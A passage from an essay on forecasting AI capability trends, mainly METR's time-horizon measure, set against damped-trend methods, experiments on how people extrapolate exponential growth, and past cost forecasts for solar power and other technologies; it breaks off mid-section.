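One safeguard is to publish more than one forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits one trend line to data from 2019 onward and another to data from 2023 onward, and gives the dates when each reaches a working day, week, month and year. It leaves out models above METR's 16-hour limit. As a check, it also fits the trend to only the models from before coding agents took off and compares the result with later models. This is a fair test of the past trend, but the paper notes that it can't show whether the trend will continue.

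The other choices in METR's analysis matter less for the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical gap between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all the models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be affected if METR had tested stronger professionals on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

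### When the measure runs out

By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that the best systems could not do. Its set included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 stretched from 5.3 to 66 hours because when a system solves nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where its limit is.

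Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January revision, METR had timed people on only five. The trend therefore relies increasingly on estimated task lengths in the range the newest systems have reached.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

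GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so its successors still had this easy stretch to cross, which may explain some of the fast growth since 2023. It can't explain the rise from one hour to about 12 hours in the year to February 2026, because that rise was entirely above the easy stretch.

Cotra also questions whether the time horizon remains as meaningful as it grows. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project that would take one person a year can usually be split into many jobs of a few weeks each. If so, a one-year task may not be much harder than a one-month task.

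### Inputs that cannot keep growing

AI has improved partly because companies have spent more on it. If a company spent $1 billion on training this year and tripled the amount every year, it would spend $243 billion five years from now. No input can grow much faster than the economy forever, and supplies of chips, electricity and human-written text are limited too. If progress depends on these inputs, a trend line fitted while they were growing quickly will be too steep once their growth slows.

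The blog post *METR Time Horizons* applied this argument to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks correctly. It estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold and still use only 10% of the budget, but one that already spends half can at most double it without a bigger budget.

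The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. A doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year. The argument could still prove right in 2027. Its weakness as a forecast is mainly the timing, because knowing that growth must slow eventually is little help in predicting next year's number.

### Trends that look smooth

A forecaster can plot dozens of AI measures, and some will form a neat line by luck. People usually publish and extend only the neat ones, so the trends that forecasters see may look more dependable than AI progress is.

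As a check, Kwa and colleagues at METR measured the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the very short tasks and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. They also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both.

Even the messier tasks had answers that a computer could check. For the November update, METR added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The newest models still improved on those of a year earlier, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

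*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizon estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Faisal puts the real-world horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Naam derived the METR-style estimates from another index of AI capability. Some of the tasks that staff assigned may also have been impossible, which would shorten an 80% horizon however good the system was. These two problems still seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anyone who reads METR's trend line as a forecast of ordinary office work will probably expect far too much. Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly, but the evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October,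 a short period for judging a trend.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units known to represent equal steps in capability, so a straight line on one measure may be a curve on another. This is a good reason to doubt statements such as "AI is improving exponentially". It matters less for forecasts of the measure itself, such as METR's time horizon next December.

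### When a trend breaks upward

Trend extrapolation can fail when growth speeds up as well as when it slows. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by reinforcement learning. Separate trend lines for older models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fitted the data best.

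In November 2026 METR published evidence of a further break in the trend. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

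*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

The size of the break is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

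Forecasters also need to know whether progress has jumped once or sped up. If a new model arrives eight months ahead of the trend and the old pace then resumes, the old trend line stays eight months behind. If the pace doubles, the line falls another year behind every year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well.

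*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, shows how much a forecast depends on whether a burst of progress is a one-time jump or a lasting speedup. If the time horizon had sped up as much as the broader index did around that model's release, the 80% horizon would have been doubling every one to two months. METR's November figure for the doubling time was 3.6 months, which suggests that much of the burst was a one-time jump.

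### Models of causes

A fitted line leaves out the causes of progress. If AI companies halved their spending tomorrow, the forecast would stay the same until worse results came in. Some modellers therefore try to include the causes in their models.

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, simulates AI research. In the model, computing power and research by people and AI determine how quickly algorithms improve. Better algorithms and more computing power produce more capable systems, which speed up the research. The modellers can slow the growth in computing power in a given year and see how much this delays the Automated Coder. Unlike a straight trend line, the model can also represent the kind of acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

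The more flexible causal model needs many more inputs than a trend line. A line needs only a level and a slope, and both can be estimated from the data. The causal model's inputs include some that nobody has measured well, such as how much faster research would go if coding took no time. The model also relies on a fitted trend to connect it to real systems. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes, so the problems with METR's tasks affect the model too.

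The most disputed choice is to let the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. In one version, which the project's forecasters used for the AI 2027 scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the second takes 6.3 and the third 5.67. The total for infinitely many doublings is

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. Critics objected that this happens whether the horizon starts at one hour or one second, so the date depends mostly on the assumed 10% and hardly at all on the measurements. There was also no reason in the data at the time to use such a curve. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

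The forecasters replied that an infinite horizon is a sensible result. An AI system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if AI ever reaches that level, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that each doubling should need fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills to manage a two-year one. Cotra's point about dividing up long projects supports them, although she doubts that dividing them up would fully work in practice.

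The reply is a good argument that the curve will steepen if AI keeps improving, but it does not show when that will start or why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 3%. At 3%, the same sum comes to more than 19 years.

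## Why forecasters flatten rising curves, and when they are right to

A damped trend is a compromise between predicting no change and extending a trend at its current rate. Growth continues, but each period adds a little less than the one before.

Everette Gardner worked on inventory forecasts for the US Navy in the 1980s, and he worried that the usual methods over-predicted demand for spare parts. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added one number to a standard method to control how quickly growth fades. They called it φ (phi). If L is the current level and T is the latest growth per period, both smoothed to reduce noise, the forecast h periods ahead is

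L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T.

If φ is 0, the bracket is 0 and the forecast is no change. If φ is 1, the bracket equals h and the forecast is a full extrapolation. If φ is between 0 and 1, the bracket stays below φ/(1 − φ) however far ahead the forecaster looks, so the curve flattens towards a ceiling.

Suppose the time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, so its base-2 logarithm rises by 1/7 a month. Without damping, the horizon doubles 24/7, or 3.43, times in 24 months and reaches 10.8 hours. With φ at 0.9 a month, the sum φ + φ² + … + φ²⁴ is 8.28 instead of 24, so the horizon doubles only 1.18 times and reaches 2.3 hours.

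| φ per month | Horizon after 24 months | Time until it reaches 8 hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 hours | 21 months | none |
| 0.98 | 6.5 hours | 28 months | 128 hours |
| 0.96 | 4.4 hours | 51 months | 10.8 hours |
| 0.95 | 3.8 hours | never | 6.6 hours |
| 0.9 | 2.3 hours | never | 2.4 hours |
| 0 | 1 hour | never | 1 hour |

Two forecasters who use 0.98 and 0.96 disagree by almost two years about when AI will manage an eight-hour task, and a third who uses 0.95 thinks it never will. Measurements would not quickly show who is right, because after two years the forecasts for 0.96 and 0.95 are 4.4 and 3.8 hours, and METR's intervals for single models are often much wider than the gap between them.

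The effect of φ also depends on the length of the period it applies to. A φ of 0.9 a month is the same as 0.28 a year, while with a φ of 0.9 a year the horizon would grow 7.6-fold in two years.

### What the forecasting competitions found

The best evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began. They hold back the last part of each series in a large collection of past data and compare how well different methods forecast it. Gardner and McKenzie tested their formula on the 1,001 series from the first competition, published in 1982. These were mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics, with some population figures. The methods had to forecast the last 18 months of the 617 monthly series, the last 8 quarters of the 203 quarterly series and the last 6 years of the 181 yearly series.

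The damped trend had an average error of 16.2%, compared with 18.1% for a straight-line trend. The errors were similar one period ahead (8.3% and 8.7%) but differed more twelve periods ahead (16.7% and 19.9%). Damping lowered the median error only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so it probably helped most by avoiding very bad forecasts in a minority of cases.

Choosing better starting values improved the forecasts by more than twice as much as damping did. Makridakis's team had run the same straight-line method with different starting values and got an average error of 22.9%.

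The benefit of damping also depended on the kind of series. In a subset of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie found that most of the yearly ones had strong trends. Their method damped only about 20% of those, and it was about as accurate on them as the straight line. Monthly and quarterly trends were much more erratic, and on these the method damped more than 70% of the time and improved accuracy. A rival system that damped every series did well on the median error but made some extremely large errors, because its forecasts fell far below the data when a strong trend continued.

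*Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) reports that the fitted φ implied some damping in 84% of the third competition's 3,003 series. In about half of those, the trend almost disappeared from the forecasts. About 12% of the series had a φ of 1. One method beat the damped trend in that competition, but it was also a compromise, equivalent to using half the slope of a fitted straight line.

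Damping can also beat a forecast with no trend. The Navy had been using a no-trend forecast for its spare parts. When Gardner tried a damped trend instead, it cut the investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million. A full linear trend produced what he calls "ridiculous levels" of stock.

These tests are good evidence about sales and economic statistics over a few months or years, but weaker evidence about AI, partly because they compared damped trends with straight lines, not exponential curves. None of them damped the logarithm of a time horizon, as the table above does. The results do suggest caution about fitting exponentials to business data, since even straight lines tended to overshoot. Gardner and McKenzie considered values of φ above 1, which make growth exponential, and thought them "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

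### How people extend curves by eye

People also flatten curves, sometimes drastically, when they extend them by judgement. Consider the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which multiplies by about 2.7 every year. After five more years it will reach 22,026.

Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in an experiment on exponential growth published by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds below a tenth of it. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar report that, on a logarithmic scale, most people who saw a table of numbers allowed for only about a fifth of the growth, and most who saw a graph about a twenty-fifth. Someone who allowed for a fifth of the growth would estimate about 400 when the correct answer was 22,026. (This calculation leaves out the fitted model's second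 term, which represents people's general willingness to name large numbers.) Allowing for a fifth of the growth over five periods flattens the curve about as much as a φ of 0.5 does, and Gardner advises forecasters to ignore the trend when φ is below 0.5.

Seeing more points on a rising curve did not improve people's forecasts. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students series that covered the same range with three, five or seven points. For a series rising from 3 to 148, the correct forecast was about 8,100. The lines the researchers fitted to the students' answers imply typical forecasts of about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. People seem to judge growth from the differences between neighbouring points, which get smaller as points are added.

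The way growth is presented can reduce the error considerably:

- **Falling series.** Timmers and Wagenaar turned the numbers round, so that 35 students saw series that shrank. The median student then allowed for more than half of the change, and the best quarter were about right.
- **Logarithmic scales.** In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the Covid-19 epidemic, participants greatly underestimated growth on ordinary graphs but did much better on logarithmic ones. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, also found that a logarithmic scale helped, in a study of 521 people.
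- **Doubling times.** Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 students from outside science and engineering and found a much smaller bias when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate.

METR publishes its trend as a doubling time and usually plots it on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who has studied that chart and still expects a slowdown therefore probably doubts that the trend will continue, rather than misreading the curve.

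People also flatten straight lines. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (1989), Lawrence and Makridakis asked 350 business students to forecast from 18 series and found that they did not extend trends as a simple regression would. People's forecasts usually fall below a rising line and above a falling one. Psychologists call this trend damping, after the statistical method.

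*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports three online experiments on why forecasters flatten trends. In the second, 299 members of a British rewards panel each saw 20 graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and clicked to forecast the next eight. The most accurate forecasters earned a bonus. The underlying trends were straight lines with either a little noise or a lot. Each person saw either mostly shallow trends or mostly steep ones. The table gives the slopes in pixels per period.

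| Set of lines | True slope | Average forecast, little noise | Average forecast, much noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| Shallow | 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| Steep | 3.8 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| Steep | 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

For the steepest line, people's forecasts rose 13% too slowly when the data had little noise and 21% too slowly when they had a lot. For the shallowest, forecasts rose too fast, at up to double the correct rate. People who had been looking at steep lines gave higher forecasts for the same line, with a slope of 3.8, than people who had been looking at shallow ones. These errors are small compared with those in the exponential growth experiments. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extended straight lines accurately and with little bias.

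### Bias or good sense

One explanation is that people start from the last data point and don't move far enough away from it. Tversky and Kahneman described this kind of under-adjustment in other judgements. If this explanation is right, damping is simply a bias, but under-adjustment can't explain why people overshoot when the trend is shallow.

The experiments themselves may also create the effect. Someone who sees twenty trends may pull each forecast towards the average of the others, which is sensible if each trend is hard to read. The shift in forecasts for the 3.8 line shows that this happens. But in their third experiment, Harvey and Reimers showed each person a single graph, and people still damped the straight and accelerating trends. People who saw a curve that was already levelling off predicted too much further growth, though this result disappeared when the researchers put the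 most extreme answers back into the analysis.

Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to a world in which growth usually fades. Animal populations, tumours and the use of new technologies tend to grow quickly at first and then level off as they run short of room or resources. Harvey and Reimers cite Gardner and McKenzie's results as evidence that expecting growth to level off improves forecasts. They also cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, flattened the trend much less than the Canadians.

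This is a good defence of damping as a general habit, but it doesn't excuse the errors in the exponential growth experiments. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would continue "uninhibited", which rules out a slowdown, and the students' forecasts were still far too low. Harvey and Reimers gave their participants no such instruction, but in the first two experiments the participants saw after every forecast that the trend had continued, and they kept damping.

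These experiments tested students, web volunteers and members of a rewards panel, not superforecasters, so they can't show whether superforecasters flatten curves more than AI experts do. Keren's study suggests one reason they might, since people who have spent years forecasting borders and elections have seen fewer sustained exponentials than people who work in AI. But superforecasters are also highly selected, and they were trained to extrapolate quantities that vary continuously.

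A simple test would be to give generalist forecasters and AI experts the same graphs, first without labels and then labelled as AI benchmarks. If their forecasts differed only once the labels appeared, the cause would be their beliefs about AI rather than a general habit of flattening curves.

### When to leave a trend undamped

McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, give a theoretical reason for damping, based on an older idea that a series is made up of segments, each with its own slope. Suppose the current trend, with growth of T per period, has a chance φ of surviving each period, and that growth after it breaks averages zero. Expected growth is then φ × T in the first period, φ² × T in the second, and so on. Adding these up gives the damped trend formula.

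On this reading, the trend will last φ/(1 − φ) more periods on average, so a φ of 0.9 a month means nine more months. That would have been a strange assumption about METR's time horizon in early 2025, when it had been doubling every seven months for about six years.

Laplace's rule can give a less arbitrary figure. If the trend has held for 72 months, the rule gives it a 73/74 chance of holding for the next month and a 73/97 chance, or about 75%, of holding for the next 24. Replacing the powers of φ with these chances gives expected growth of about 7.7-fold over two years, compared with 10.8-fold if the trend holds throughout. A forecaster who works from base rates can therefore end up close to the trend line if they count the months in which the trend held rather than the months in which a milestone was not reached.

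Even the 7.7-fold figure depends on the assumption that growth after a break averages zero. If the new trend is on average as steep as the old one, the best forecast of the logarithm is the undamped trend, however often breaks occur. So a forecaster who damps an AI trend needs a reason to think that growth will be slower, on average, after a break. Limits on spending, chips and electricity are a reason to expect slower growth, but AI's help with research is a reason to expect faster growth.

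Growth in the time horizon did speed up. In February 2025, when the horizon was one hour, damping the trend with a φ of 0.9 a month would have kept the forecast below 2.4 hours forever. Even the undamped trend, which doubled every seven months, proved far too low within a year, so damping would have made the forecast worse.

Gardner recommends fitting the damping parameter φ to the data instead of choosing it by judgement. A strong trend with little noise will produce a value near 1, and he warns that the damped trend may forecast too low for such series. He also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues' rule that forecasters should damp heavily when they look further ahead than the record goes back. When he forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, he often has to look that far ahead because mergers and policy changes make the older data useless, yet he still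 has strong reasons to expect growth.

However, fitting φ to past growth can mislead, because growth can stay perfectly steady until a technology hits a physical or financial constraint. A value near 1 is therefore easiest to justify when the record is long and smooth and the forecaster can also explain what drives the growth and why it will last throughout the forecast period.

That second condition is harder to meet for longer forecasts. With a seven-month doubling time and a damping factor φ of 0.98 a month, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in the first year, compared with 3.3-fold without damping. Over ten years, it grows about 83-fold with damping and about 145,000-fold without it.

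## How the two methods did on other technologies

Many technologies have decades of recorded prices, so researchers can test trend extrapolation on past data, as the M competitions did with business series. Most of these tests use cost, because researchers can compare inflation-adjusted prices across products as different as beer and computer memory.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters usually extend cost trends with one of two rules. Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, the law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

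C = B × e^(−m × t)

C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline.

Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, for aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

C = B × x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w sets how quickly the cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

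The two laws give almost the same forecast when production grows steadily. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, then under Wright's law the cost falls at the constant rate m = w × g, as it does under Moore's law. For example, if a product's cumulative output doubles every three years and its cost falls 20% with each doubling, its cost falls about 7% a year.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when annual production stops growing. A manufacturer that has made 8,000 units and makes 2,000 more each year needs four years to double its cumulative output, eight years to double it again and sixteen for the doubling after that. Under Wright's law the cost would fall more and more slowly, while under Moore's law it would keep falling at the old rate. People who expect AI progress to slow when spending on computing slows are reasoning along the lines of Wright's law.

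### Tests on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Besides the two laws, they tried Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual production, and two combinations of these formulas. For each year in a record, they fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the costs in the later years.

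Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it. Forecast accuracy depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the formula. Beer and sodium were among the easiest to forecast.

Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went. Nagy and colleagues measured them by the square root of the error in the logarithm of the cost, which rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The typical error they expected was therefore a factor of two after about a decade and roughly a factor of five after two decades.

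A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount, so agreement between them gives a forecaster little reassurance.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used six years of data at a time to make 6,391 backdated forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. They assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift, and their errors grew with the forecast horizon about as that model implies. The average squared error was about twice what the simplest version of the model predicts, because good years tended to follow good years. Adjusting for these runs produced accurate error ranges, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen the size of the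 adjustment to fit the same errors.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Further ahead, progress was somewhat slower than the trend implied, but few records are long enough to test this. Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to 16 years, the most tested in the main analysis.

They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had been $0.82 a watt in 2013. The figures they used imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030 and a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.10. They gave panels about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. The range for this 17-year forecast was very wide even though they had 33 years of data and the trend was steady.

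Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable. On a logarithmic scale, a technology's typical yearly deviation from its trend was about three-quarters as large as its yearly improvement. If METR's time horizon followed the same pattern, a forecast that extended six years of data at a seven-month doubling time would typically be off by a factor of four after 21 months. The fivefold miss between February 2025 and November 2026 would then be unremarkable. This is only a rough guide, because the pattern comes from data on costs, and the time horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

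Steady long-run trends can also hide sudden jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to track the best available electronic components. They counted an advance when the best level rose by more than about 26% between observations. In 29 capabilities they studied closely, 78% of the bursts of progress lasted a single year. On average, the first year accounted for 79% of the gain over three years, but this figure is bound to be high because they counted only three-year periods that began with an advance.

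They then tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Adding data about the range of products and the competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts from past advances alone. The extra information in the combined formula that Nagy and colleagues dropped had not improved forecasts either.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues compared expert elicitations for six energy technologies with four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, and scored both against actual costs in 2019. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range of likely values.

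The models did better than the experts. Both gave ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts'. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work. The experts seem to have been overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

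Six technologies is a small sample, and none of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. The technologies also belong to one industry, and government support pushed several of their costs down together, so the six results are not independent. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

Both methods underestimated progress, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. Damping the trends would have made the models' forecasts worse.

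The losers in this contest were domain experts, not generalist forecasters, so in energy it was the specialists who expected too little change.

Batteries for electric trucks are a more recent example. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that point to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends using Wright's law instead. The price has fallen by 28% with each doubling of production, and on that basis the paper forecasts $27 for 2050.

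That forecast also depends heavily on how much production grows, which a forecaster using Wright's law has to predict separately. Getting from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings. At the recent growth rate of 60% a year, that would take only six years, so the forecast of $27 for 2050 implies that production will soon grow much more slowly.

Experts may also be cautious for social reasons that don't affect a formula. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power's costs had fallen that much.

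### Solar power

Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and that the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. Since 1980 it had dropped by about 10% a year, but most official projections assumed that the fall would slow sharply.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams made the projections with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and climate together and inform the UN climate panel. The table compares the projections with the trend and what happened.

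| | Fall in cost per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of cost in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| A rate faster than every projection | 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend in panel prices | 10% | 35% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

Extending the trend would also have been too cautious, but it would have come much closer than any of the 2,905 projections. Way and colleagues add that a 2010 forecast using Wright's law was far more accurate about solar costs in 2020 than any forecast from these teams or the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

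The models went wrong partly because of limits that the modellers had added. Many already included Wright's law, but they also had a "floor cost" below which the cost of solar power could never fall. The modellers added such limits because the models choose the cheapest mix of energy, often with all future prices known in advance. Without limits, they might switch to solar faster than anyone could build it. But nobody knew where the floors should be, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

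The IEA presents its scenarios as descriptions of what would follow from given policies and assumptions, not as forecasts, and it attaches no probabilities to them. Way and colleagues accept that the word "projection" is meant to convey this. It is a fair defence of a scenario in which governments do little, since governments did more. It is a weaker defence of the scenarios in Way and colleagues' comparison, which assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation and still put solar costs consistently too high. Governments and companies also need an estimate of what solar power will cost, and many will use a well-known scenario if they have nothing better.

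The IEA's forecasts of solar power were too low, and simple extrapolation's were too high. In 2014 the agency's high-renewables scenario had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version. Farmer and Lafond instead extended two trends. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year over three decades and supplied 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. At those rates, solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027.

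Figures in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) show how both predictions have fared. Solar power generated 1.9 of the world's 31 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 6%. If its share grows by 15% a year from there, far more slowly than in the past, it will pass the IEA's 16% in about 2031. But 1.9 petawatt-hours is only about 2.4% of the useful energy the world consumes, while the 2014 extrapolation implied about 6% of energy by 2024. The two percentages use slightly different definitions of energy, but solar's share would now have to double every year to reach 20% by 2027.

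Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Market share cannot exceed 100%, and growing output requires factories, land and grid connections. A falling cost faces no such limits until it nears the cost of materials.

Way and colleagues tested their method on past data for solar, wind and batteries, and most of the actual costs fell within its 95% ranges. But they gave it the actual production figures for the forecast years, so the test shows how well production predicts cost. Someone forecasting in 2010 would have had to guess production too. Way and colleagues also found that the IEA's projections and the integrated assessment models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels, whose costs had not been falling steadily.

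### Trends that stopped

Nuclear power grew in the 1970s about as fast as wind and solar have grown since, and then levelled off. Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast made in 1980 from past output would have been far more optimistic than one made later. Stricter safety rules made plants more expensive and slower to build, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Demand for electricity in rich countries also grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

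The cost of nuclear power never followed a falling trend, and in the United States it rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, expert forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond mention this as an example of how shared information, herding or vested interests can mislead experts. A forecaster who extended the recorded costs would at least have expected them to rise, but one who assumed that nuclear power must get cheaper with experience, as aeroplanes had, would have made the same mistake as the experts.

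Aircraft speed rose steadily for half a century. The Wright brothers flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the Boeing 707 carried passengers at about 600 in 1958. If speed had risen twentyfold again over the next 55 years, airliners would have flown at 12,000 miles an hour by 2013, but they still fly at a little under 600. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns far more fuel, and sonic booms led governments to restrict supersonic flights over land. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but few passengers would pay to fly on it.

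The rise in processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, ended even more abruptly. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. At the same pace, a doubling every 2.7 years, processors would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, when the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz. The cause was heat. Engineers had kept it under control by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but below a certain voltage too much current leaks through. Chip makers put several processors on each chip instead of raising clock speed.

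The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after 2004. Someone forecasting progress in computing would have done well by extending that trend, but would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred by extending the trend in clock speed.

Engineers understood drag and heat, so an expert could have identified the obstacle, which a trend line would not have shown. But experts also predicted floors for the cost of solar power, and costs fell below them. Knowing that a limit exists is much more useful when someone can calculate where it is.

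### Which technologies get into the data

Farmer and Lafond argue that breaks in trends are too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasts. Their data contain several breaks, and their error ranges include the resulting errors. This argument is good if breaks are as common in their data as in the world, but there are reasons to doubt that they are.

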